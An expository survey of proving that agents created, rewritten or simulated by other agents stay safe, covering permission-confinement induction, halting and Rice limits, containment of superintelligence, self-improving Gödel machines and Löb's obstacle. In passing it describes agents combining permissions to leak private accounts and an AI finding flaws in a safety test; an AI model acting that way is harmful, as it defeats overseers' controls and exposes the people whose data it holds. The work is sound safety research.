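# Proving that agents created or simulated by other agents are safe

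## What must be proved, and about which agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and some of those actions can create other agents. Suppose a company asks an agent to renew its office lease. The agent writes a helper agent to run the project. The helper starts two more agents, one to collect the rents of similar offices and one to predict how the landlord's negotiator will respond to an offer. The predictor has a language model play the negotiator, including any bluffing, through several rounds of bargaining. There are now four agents, plus the simulated negotiator, and the company has examined only the first.

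Logicians, software engineers and AI safety researchers have studied whether anyone can prove, before an agent creates others, that all the agents descended from it will be safe. The answer depends heavily on what "safe" means and on how each new agent comes about. An agent that makes another is its creator, the new agent is its child, and an agent's descendants are its children, their children, and so on.

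### Which agents leave something to inspect

A child that its creator builds from scratch is the easiest to examine, because its code exists before it runs. Somebody can read the code of the helper in the lease example and refuse to start it. But the code may be a small part of the child. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes present agents as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device by software called a harness. Inspecting such a child means inspecting the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the harness, the available tools and any instructions the creator wrote.

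An agent can also rewrite itself. The new version is a successor, a child intended to take over its creator's goals and work, and it too exists as a program before the switch. The old version inspects the new one and then disappears, so if a rewrite damages the routine that inspects later rewrites, nothing in the chain will catch the next mistake.

Starting a copy of an agent adds no new code, so a proof that holds for the program on every input, with any permissions, also holds for the copy. A proof that relies on the original's instructions or memory may not hold, because a copy with a new task differs from the original in those respects.

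The simulated negotiator has no separate program to inspect. On one view of language models, a predictive system is a simulator that runs models of the things it predicts, and each modelled thing is a simulacrum. Bereska and Gavves, of the University of Amsterdam, warn that agents may emerge by accident from such a system's internal processes. WillPetillo (2025), in *Simulators vs Agents*, adds that the simulated patterns can include the goals and reasoning of human-like agents even if the underlying model has no goals. An inspector can examine the model's weights, which can produce this negotiator and countless others, and later a transcript. If an agent predicts another program by running its code, the inspector can read that code, but human negotiators have no source code. However, the simulacrum can affect the world only through what the predictor does with the output, so limiting the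 predictor's permissions also limits the simulacrum.

### What a formal proof consists of

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually machine-checked, that a model of a system meets a written specification. The model describes the system's possible states and the steps between them. The specification defines acceptable behaviour in logic. The proof derives the specification from the model, and everything assumed without proof is the trusted base.

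A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls how all other programs reach memory and hardware). Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, give a machine-checked proof linking an abstract specification of the kernel to its C code, in a system of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. They assume that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The project's page *What the Proofs Assume* says that the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, and lists further assumptions about how the assembly layer manages the processor's caches. A fault in any of these could break the running kernel even though the proof is valid.

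The part of the trusted base that checks proofs can be very small. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark put it at 300 lines of Python, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. This helps when the creator is clever but untrusted, since the creator can do the hard work of finding the proof.

Other checkers approve or reject a system, with or without an attached proof. A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. For created agents, soundness guarantees that every approved agent is safe, while an incomplete checker rejects some safe, useful ones.

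The word "safety" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. A safety property then states that some specified bad event never happens. If an execution σ violates the property P, there must be a point at which the damage is done and no continuation can repair it:

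σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. "The predictor never emails the landlord" is a safety property. "The company eventually gets a draft lease" is a liveness property, which means that something good happens in the end, and no finite stretch of waiting can refute it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

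Safety and liveness call for different proofs. To prove safety, the prover looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is always true. Proving liveness usually requires some quantity that falls as the program runs and cannot fall forever. Safety is easier to prove, but a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter Computer Things. This limitation is explicit in recent work on agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines "prefix safety", which requires everything an agent has done so far to stay within the bounds of its original task. The property holds whether or not the agent ever finishes.

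### The induction over descendants

Write a₀ for the first agent, C(a, b) for "a creates b", and S(a) for "a has the safety property". Let R(a) mean that a finite number of creation steps, possibly none, leads from a₀ to a. The target is

for every a: R(a) → S(a)

and two premises would establish it:

S(a₀)

for every a and b: S(a) and C(a, b) → S(b)

The two premises are that the first agent is safe and that every child of a safe agent is safe. The helper is then safe because the first agent is, the predictor is safe because the helper is, and so on. Every descendant is a finite number of generations from a₀, so the argument covers all of them even if the tree never stops growing. Nobody has to know in advance what the descendants will look like or how many there will be. All the difficulty is in proving the second premise.

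Let W(a) be the set of folders agent a may write to, and suppose the software that runs the agents refuses to start a child b of a unless W(b) ⊆ W(a). We can prove by induction that every descendant a of the first agent a₀ may write only to folders that a₀ may write to, or W(a) ⊆ W(a₀). This holds trivially for a₀. If it holds for a, it also holds for b, because W(b) ⊆ W(a) ⊆ W(a₀). The proof doesn't depend on the child's code or motives, so it holds even if b is malware. It does assume that the software enforces the rule and that permissions don't grow afterwards.

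Working systems have versions of this. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents at Amazon, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. When an agent asks to start a child, the runtime compares the requested permissions with the parent's recorded ones and refuses any request that exceeds them. Despite this check, even a direct child's permissions can exceed those recorded for the root agent, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches in the version-control system, which the parent's record does not list. The machine-checked theorem therefore bounds every descendant's permissions by the root's recorded permissions plus each ancestor's own branches and mail. In proofs by induction, the desired property often does not carry over from one step to the next, and the prover has to find a different invariant that does.

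The theorem also stops applying once a human grants an agent more permissions. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar runtime, in which delegating to a child reduces authority (permission to act outside the agent's sandbox), and authority grows only when the host or the runtime explicitly increases it.

### Where "does not harm people" breaks the argument

Now let S(a) mean "a does not harm people". The specification is already a problem before the induction begins. Franco and Gershenson call danger at least partially subjective. Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but not her, and both may approve a program that harms Eve in a way neither can see. Franco and Gershenson leave the definition of danger to ethics and proceed as if they already had an example of a dangerous program.

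Even a definition that everyone accepted would need a model of whatever the agent might harm. In the discussion under Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Another commenter conceded much of this, agreeing that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the commenter asked how one would specify that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, which would be much harder for biology. A third participant asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human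 brain would always act safely. He gave a narrower aim, which was infrastructure that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break, for instance by extracting cryptographic keys. That seems a sensible aim, but it is different from proving that an agent will always act safely.

Even if all this were solved, the second premise would still be hard to establish. The folder rule passes from creator to child because the runtime imposes it on every child. Harmlessness does not pass down this way, because a harmless agent can write a harmful program by mistake, as programmers do. A stronger invariant, "harmless, and makes only children of the same kind", depends on the creator's ability to judge programs. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program. A creator that reasons in the same logic as its child also faces the Löbian obstacle,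 which is that a consistent agent cannot prove that everything provable in its own logic is true.

In 2023, Luke Marks asked how anyone can ensure that all simulacra are safe if simulacra can run simulations of their own, to any depth. In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), he took the Löbian obstacle as a reason to abandon formal proof by inspection and look for informal, partial guarantees.

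Even when the induction succeeds, it proves something only about each agent separately, and harm may require several agents. Suppose the rent collector can read the company's private accounts but has no network access, while the predictor has network access but cannot read the accounts. Neither can leak the accounts alone, but together they can if they can exchange messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it by combining what they have. Its minimal counterexample uses only three capabilities. The folder rule avoids this problem because any number of agents confined to subsets of W(a₀) are still, taken together, confined to W(a₀). A ban on leaks lacks this property, so a proof that it holds must treat the agents and their channels as one system.

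### Four meanings of partial verification

Someone who claims to have verified a tree of agents in part may mean one of four rather different things.

The proof may cover only some agents. Franco and Gershenson define a certification method as a procedure that is never wrong about the agents it certifies, though it need not reach an answer on the others. If an agent in a tree is uncertified, the induction stops there and proves nothing about the agents below it. A rule against starting uncertified children prevents this, but it also excludes some harmless ones.

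A proof may cover only some properties, so the word "verified" can mislead readers about what has been proved. Eisenach and colleagues say that their theorems bound what a tool call can do but do not address whether the model should have made the call. They also do not claim a safety theorem for a whole session. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise excludes the ethics of the original request, the translation of ordinary language into formal policy, and physical consequences that its model omits.

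A proof may cover only a limited depth or time, such as three generations of children or a thousand steps. An agent that behaves well for a thousand steps and wipes a disk on the next one would still pass. The proof becomes a full guarantee if the runtime enforces the limit, by blocking the creation of a fourth generation or stopping the agent after a thousand steps.

Lastly, the proof may bound a probability. Franco and Gershenson call an agent (ε, h)-safe if, for inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use, the probability of a dangerous request within h steps is below ε. They reject measuring the fraction of an agent's requests that are dangerous, because an agent certain to do one terrible thing in a very long run would score as almost perfectly safe. Their definition gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not draw inputs at random, so for that case they suggest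 measuring how hard it is to construct a dangerous input. Bounds of this kind also weaken as the tree of agents grows. If each agent has at most a one in a thousand chance of causing harm and nothing else is known, the bounds for a tree of a thousand agents add up to one, which guarantees nothing.

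## Deciding whether an arbitrary new program is safe

The induction over descendants would be easy with a perfect safety test, a procedure that takes the code of any proposed child, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the child is safe. The first agent would start only children that pass and require them to apply the same test to their own children. No such test can exist, even if "safe" only means never emailing the landlord.

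### A child that waits for another program

Let M be any program that only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. An agent proposes to start this child:

run M

if M ever stops, email the landlord

The child emails the landlord if and only if the program M stops, so a perfect test for "never emails the landlord" would reveal whether any given M stops. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case.

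The usual proof starts by assuming that a program H can decide, for any program p and any input, whether p stops on that input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

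M can be an ordinary program, such as a search through the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is none, so the child is safe if and only if he was right. A safety test that worked for every child would also have to settle every mathematical question of this form.

The difficulty is lopsided. If the child is unsafe, running it in a sandbox with a fake email server will expose it eventually, because a violation of a safety property always happens at some finite point. If the child is safe, the sandbox run goes on forever and nobody learns anything. So a patient inspector can catch every unsafe child, but no procedure, however long it may take, can eventually approve every safe child without also approving some unsafe ones. (Run such a procedure alongside the sandbox, and one of the two would always finish, which would solve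 the halting problem.)

Searching for proofs in a fixed formal system is one such procedure, so for every trustworthy system of axioms, there is some safe child that the axioms can't prove safe. One example, based on Gödel's work, is a child that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and emails the landlord only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the child never sends the email and is safe, but no proof from those axioms can show this. A stronger set of axioms can prove this child safe, but there is another safe child that the stronger set can't prove safe.

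### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that this problem extends beyond emails. A program computes a partial function, which may give no output for some inputs because the program can run forever. Let φₓ be the partial function that program x computes, and let P be any set of such functions, such as the safe ones. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every x whether φₓ is in P, unless P is empty or contains every computable partial function.

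The proof reuses the child above. Let f₀ be the function with no outputs at all. Suppose f₀ is not in P, and pick some program q whose function is in P. For any M, build the program

on input y: run M, then compute q(y)

If M stops, this program computes the same function as q, which is in P. If M runs forever, the program computes f₀, which is not in P. Deciding membership in P would therefore decide whether M stops. If f₀ is in P, the same argument works with a q outside P and the answers swapped.

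Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written. An inspector can easily decide whether the code is under a thousand lines or contains a call to the email server. Whether the program stops within a thousand steps on a given input is also decidable, by running it for a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't apply to this property because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

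The theorem applies to agents that rewrite themselves. An agent that wants a faster version of itself would like to confirm that the new code does exactly what the old code did, but no general test can do this. Franco and Gershenson prove that, given one dangerous program, no algorithm can predict whether a present agent will run it or another program that behaves the same way. A blacklist of dangerous code can therefore always miss disguised versions.

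### Applying the limit to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. It splits containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether program R will harm humans when its input is D, the state of the world. Control(R, D) then lets R run if and only if the answer is no. The proof that Harm is undecidable uses a program called HaltHarm, which differs from the child in the lease example only in its last line. HaltHarm runs an arbitrary Turing machine and harms humans if that machine halts.

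The extension from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence assumes that the machine can simulate any other program and that the world may present it with any program to simulate. The result then holds even for a single fixed machine, because the undecidable question becomes whether a given situation D, out of infinitely many, would lead the machine to do harm.

The paper's result is narrower than its title suggests. It defines a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Switching a machine off prevents harm but doesn't count as containment, because it also prevents harmless actions. In the terms used earlier, the paper proves that no checker is both sound and complete. It concludes that the best case in practice is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is correct,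 but all of the errors can be refusals of harmless actions, so a checker need not let any harmful ones through.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification and dismissed it. They wrote that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, while a machine useful against epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and the whole world as input. A month after publication, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. In practice, they argued, only particular programs matter, and engineers can design these to be verifiable, as Omohundro also argued. The assumption that the AI can simulate anything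 need not hold either, because engineers could in principle build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

This last suggestion has held up less well than the rest. Agents now routinely write and run code, and the general-purpose computer in Franco and Gershenson's account is what CSER hoped to do without. But the logical point still holds. A laptop can run any program, yet it is still possible to prove things about the laptop when it runs payroll software, or about what a program on it can reach when it has no network connection. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, which argues from Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability guarantees that some questions about such a system have no general method of solution, but the question somebody cares about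 may not be one of them.

### Building only machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the impossibility and look for a way to design AIs that avoid it. They assume there is already a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Even with such a judge, no verifier can decide for every AI whether the judge would always approve its outputs. To show why, they describe an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on the AI's own code, then produces a bad output if the verifier approves the AI and a good one if not.

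Melo and colleagues propose building AIs from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it, instead of inspecting arbitrary AIs. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. A standard neural network does, since it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input is always L bits long, one can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and show each output to the judge. This is impossible in practice, because an email of a thousand characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits. They also suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and substituting a harmless dummy output whenever the judge rejects one, which takes less computation.

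The condition that inputs have a fixed size matters more than the paper's title suggests, because halting alone does not make safety decidable. Suppose a child takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and emails the landlord if M has stopped by then. The child halts on every input, but it is safe for all n only if M never stops, so deciding whether it is safe is as hard as the halting problem. Safety does become decidable if a single step limit holds for all inputs. A program that always stops within k steps can read at most k bits, so checking it on finitely many inputs is enough.

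A global step counter, one of the mechanisms Melo and colleagues propose, imposes such a limit. They introduce it because an agent that repeatedly calls a language model may never halt, even if the model halts after each reply. Creating children can also produce a loop, though they don't discuss this. Suppose each agent performs one step of M, hands the result to a child, and stops. Every agent halts almost at once, but the chain still runs M forever. A family of agents therefore needs a single counter shared across the whole tree.

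They also propose a utility function in which the penalty for continuing grows until it outweighs any reward. This gives an agent that follows its utility function a reason to stop, but a counter is a stronger safeguard because it also works on agents that don't. They are clear that a system that halts isn't necessarily safe. Halting only makes it possible to check for safety, assuming someone can write the judge.

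### One finite system, or all of them

The most detailed reply to Melo and colleagues is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He agrees with them that a single finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, but uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that this does not extend to a guarantee covering every finite system.

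By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") that are true of every finite structure, even though an algorithm can check a sentence against any one finite structure. The proof uses the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from start to halt, on a grid of times and memory cells. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence if and only if M halts, so the sentence's negation is true of every finite grid if and only if M never halts. Running M alongside an algorithm that listed the sentences true of every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

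Checking even a single agent can take a very long time. Franco and Gershenson show that deciding the safety of an agent with bounded context, values and running time is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is just as hard when the inspector has a full description of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar bound and concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, assuming that problems of this class have no fast solution.

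This objection hardly affects the halting proposal if someone builds one agent with a fixed memory and a fixed step limit, since there is only one finite system to check. If every rewritten version must fit on the same machine, there are still only finitely many versions. The objection matters when agents can acquire more hardware or start ever more children, because then no single finite system contains everything that might happen. Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all properties, but not proofs of particular ones. For instance, the folder rule holds for trees of every size. Researchers have also found classes of systems in which they can verify unbounded numbers of agents automatically.

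### Whether safety survives a rewrite

An agent that rewrites itself raises a further question. Given that the present version is safe, will the next one be? Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by an operator Φ, which takes the code x of the present version and always returns some code Φ(x) for the next. What the next version does may depend only on what the present version does, and not on how somebody happened to write its code. With P as the set of safe functions and f₀ as the function with no outputs, he assumes that:

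f₀ is unsafe

the successor of a program that computes f₀ is also unsafe

some safe program q has an unsafe successor

He proves that no algorithm can then decide, for every x, whether x and its successor Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. Whether a program has the same status as its successor depends only on the function the program computes. Programs that compute f₀ have this property and q lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

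The proof is correct. However, he goes on to a corollary with much more practical interest, that even for a system we know is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This does not follow from the theorem. (The counterexample and the repair below are this report's own analysis and do not come from his paper.)

Let Φ replace every program with one that never outputs anything. Gumbau Mezquita counts this silent program as unsafe, so all his assumptions hold. Every program's successor is therefore unsafe. Anyone can then decide whether a safe system will have a safe successor, because the answer is always "no". It is still undecidable whether an arbitrary program x has the same safety status as its successor, but only because this is equivalent to asking whether x is unsafe.

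Gumbau Mezquita's example showing that his assumptions can be satisfied has the same defect. A program is "safe" in this example if it gives an output for every input, and Φ removes every output except the one for input 0. No successor is safe, so the answer is again always "no".

The assumption about f₀ is also an odd one for a theory of safety, since a program that never outputs anything never does anything bad. Reversing it repairs the argument. Assume instead that:

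f₀ is safe

the successor of a program that computes f₀ is also safe

some safe program q has an unsafe successor

For any M, we can build a program x that, on input y, runs M and then computes q(y). If M never stops, x computes f₀, and if M stops, x computes the same function as q. Both functions are safe, so x is safe whatever M does. But its successor is safe exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could decide, for every safe system, whether its successor is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

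The lease agents can serve as an example. Suppose the predictor's outputs are numbered notes, drafts to the landlord and emails to the landlord, and only the emails are unsafe. Each new version emails whatever the old version would have drafted, and adds one to the number on each note. A silent version has a silent successor, but if a version writes drafts, its successor emails them. The repaired assumptions hold, so no algorithm can decide for every safe version whether the next one will email the landlord.

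The same example refutes Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety. If the first version answers every input with note 1, the second with note 2, and so on, the system never stops changing, yet a simple induction proves that no version ever sends an email. The conclusion fails even under his original assumptions, which hold in this example too if "safe" also requires an answer to every input. He does accept that limiting Φ to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid his theorem, while ruling out some self-improvement.

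*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar limit for improvement: no universal procedure can certify that a proposed modification makes an agent better. Here too, the proofs concern a procedure that must judge every possible modification.

### Programs designed to be provable

A creator has an advantage over the inspectors in all these theorems because it chooses what to build. It can write a child with no means of sending email, and the proof that this child never emails the landlord is then very short. If it cannot prove a design safe, it can discard it and try another. Rice's theorem, which is about deciding properties of arbitrary programs, did not prevent Klein and colleagues from proving one particular kernel correct.

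Gumbau Mezquita tries to rule this out with a theorem about checkers that run in limited time. He argues that for any such checker, there is a program that behaves well wherever the checker looks and badly everywhere else. In his model, the checker sees only the program's behaviour on a finite list of inputs. The theorem is therefore a good argument against treating tests as proofs, but it does not apply to a checker that reads the code. If the code contains no route to the email server, the program cannot reach the server on any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

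His argument about supervision depends on the same model. He holds that only a general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, so each supervisor needs its own supervisor, without end. But a supervisor can be very simple if the supervised system has to supply a proof, as in proof-carrying code. He also discusses that approach, and fairly objects that an agent would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

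Sometimes the creator need not give up any useful behaviour. If any program M is put behind a filter that blocks emails to the landlord, the combination is provably safe. If M was already safe, the filter blocks nothing, so the combination does just what M did, a little more slowly. Every safe behaviour is therefore the behaviour of some provably safe program, even though no test can recognise all the safe programs.

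This works because a filter can detect an email to the landlord before it is sent. If the filter must instead stop an agent from starting an unsafe child, the output it must check is itself a program. Blocking every unsafe program and no safe ones would require a perfect safety test, which does not exist. The designer can therefore only choose whether the filter errs by blocking some safe programs or by allowing some unsafe ones.

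### Tests that err in one direction

The usual choice is a one-sided test, meaning one that is sound but not complete.

Termination checkers are a mature example. To show that a loop ends, a checker looks for something that must run out, such as the unread offers in a list. It approves the loop if it finds one, and otherwise reports the result as unknown, since the loop may still end. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) describes such tools as approximations to an undecidable problem and tests leading language models on the same tasks, taken from the software verification competition SV-COMP. The models have to predict whether a program halts on all inputs. A model that predicts a program can run forever must also supply a witness, which is a machine-checkable formal description of the endless run. This requirement is sensible because a language model's unsupported guess can be wrong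 in either direction.

The type systems of programming languages are another kind of one-sided test, which programmers use daily. A type system labels each part of a program according to what it may hold or do, and rejects combinations that could go wrong, such as adding a number to a piece of text. Labels can also mark which functions may use the network. A type checker could then reject any child whose code contains a call to the email server outside an approved function. It would reject the child that runs M and then emails the landlord, without checking whether M stops. The only drawback of avoiding the halting problem this way is that the checker rejects a harmless program if M never stops.

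If several such tests are all sound, a child that passes any one of them is safe, so one can combine them freely. But *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no finite collection of them catches every safe program. There is also no best test. Each test misses some safe program, and anyone who proves that program safe by other means can add it to the approved list. This produces a slightly better test that still misses other safe programs.

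*Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a one-sided test for another problem, that an AI might create a person by accident. The essay considers an AI that tries to predict human beings as accurately as possible. The most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is also a person. If the AI tried millions of such models and deleted those that predicted badly, it would be killing people. In the lease example, a sufficiently faithful simulation of the landlord's negotiator might have experiences of its own.

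Yudkowsky's answer was the nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for everything that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for everything else. A 0 means that the program is definitely not a person and the AI may run it. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear most of an AI's models, so that only models of actual people would need finer tests. In principle, this requires only enough of a theory of consciousness to know when a process is not conscious.

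The construction with M shows that no perfect test for persons can exist, if we grant that some program would be a person when run. A program that runs M, and then runs the person program if M stops, will contain a person exactly when M stops (provided M itself contains none). So a test for persons can be one-sided at best. Rice's theorem does not settle the question, because being a person may depend on how a program computes and not only on its outputs.

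Nobody has a useful nonperson predicate, and Yudkowsky said that he had no nontrivial one. The difficulty is more basic than with termination or types. Designers can prove a termination checker sound because stopping has an exact definition, but there is no agreed definition of a person, so they cannot prove a nonperson predicate sound unless it is too strict to be useful. *nonperson predicate*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages, gives the example of a test that clears rocks and treats everything else as a possible person. A useful test must clear enough programs to build a capable AI, including some that model humans reasonably well.

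There are also practical obstacles. The commenter butnaru noticed that the test must not itself simulate a person while evaluating a program, which rules out the obvious method of running the program to see how it behaves. A reply under Yudkowsky's essay explains that leaving the problem to the AI does not help either, because the AI would have to come to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. And an AI under pressure to predict humans accurately is likely to find the flaws in any such test, since the most accurate models that pass may well be ones that should have failed.

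## Successors that reason with the same logic as their creator

A creator can refuse to start any child unless it has a proof that the child is safe. If the creator's logic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, this test never passes an unsafe child. It may also reject some safe children, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. The problem becomes harder when the child also acts on proofs of its own, because the creator then has to prove something about proofs that nobody has found yet.

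### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. One part of the program deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher looks for ways to improve the whole. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own initial code and its utility, such as its expected future reward. It then generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof, until it has proved this "target theorem":

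utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of carrying on as before

The machine then switches, and the replacement may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already counts any better replacement that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. (Strictly, they need to be sound, because consistent axioms can still prove false statements.)

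Suppose the machine could replace its proof searcher with one that runs twice as fast. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove such a change worthwhile. Asked what would prevent later changes from being destructive, he answered that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the changes that follow from it. But that proof has to cover rewrites that the new searcher will choose, and the only information the machine has about them is that each will come with a proof. To show that they will be improvements, it must show that whatever the new searcher proves is true. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that the machine can't do this if the new searcher uses the same axioms as the old one.

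They also found a difficulty on the other side of the inequality, because the machine can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might find a bogus proof that led it to the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't show that a rewrite is better than staying unchanged.

Some rewrites avoid both problems. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine is running a long set-up phase when it could get the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. No alternative is better than pressing the lever immediately, so a short proof is enough to justify the rewrite. But the replacement only presses a lever, so the machine can predict everything the replacement will do.

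Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with benchmark tests. A coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code, and each working version joins an archive from which later versions descend. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a follow-up, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. However, a benchmark only approximates the real objective, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a result in which the gap between the two causes the true score to fall, even though the system never changes its goals.

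### What the creator has to prove

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated the logical problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", so called because a line of agents, each making another on the same pattern, resembles a row of identical tiles. Let T be an agent's logic, which includes at least ordinary arithmetic, and let G(x) mean "action x achieves the goal". In the lease example, the goal might be that the company's accounts stay private. The agent takes an action x only if it has a proof of G(x) in T.

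Starting a child is itself an action, so the creator needs a proof that starting the child achieves the goal. If the creator could list everything the child will do, it could check each action separately. Usually it can't, because the child is meant to handle situations the creator hasn't thought through, or to think better than the creator does. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, call the problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as one part of ensuring that an "intelligence explosion" serves human interests. An agent that only wants to improve itself faces the same problem. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, the agent's future self is just another part of the environment.

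So the creator has to approve the child from its design alone. Write □P for "T proves P". From the child's code, the creator can establish that

the child takes x → □G(x)

What it needs to establish is that

the child takes x → G(x)

The missing link is

□G(x) → G(x)

which states that if T proves an action achieves the goal, the action really does achieve it. Everyone who relies on T accepts this without a second thought.

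Fallenstein and Soares study a more concrete design that needs the same link. An untrusted "suggester" proposes an action, with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the check fails. A person can see that this agent never does worse than the default, because it either takes the default or takes an action that T has proved is at least as good. The agent needs the same argument to approve a child built like itself, but the argument assumes that what T proves is true.

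### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a logic can establish □P → P only when it can already prove P:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

This applies to any consistent T that can express enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs (and trivially to an inconsistent one, which proves everything). The proof uses three facts about such logics:

if T proves A, then T proves □A

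T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B)

T proves □A → □□A

It also uses Gödel's method for making a sentence refer to itself. For any P, this method produces a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves me, then P":

L ↔ (□L → P)

Assume that T proves □P → P. Working inside T, suppose that L is provable. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, that implication is also provable. The statement that L is provable, □L, is provable as well. P is therefore provable, and the assumption □P → P then gives P.

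T therefore proves □L → P. L is equivalent to this statement, so T proves L. Because T proves L, it also proves □L. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

Let x be the action of publishing the company's accounts. If T proves □G(x) → G(x) for every action, it does so for this one, and by Löb's theorem T proves that publishing the accounts keeps them private. A creator that could approve children on general grounds could therefore approve anything. Substituting "0 = 1" for P in Löb's theorem also gives Gödel's result that a logic able to prove its own consistency must be inconsistent.

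By Löb's theorem, T proves □G(x) → G(x) for exactly those actions x where T proves G(x). The creator can therefore trust its child's proofs about an action only if it could have approved the action itself. To use this, it would have to do the child's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of making a child that can reason.

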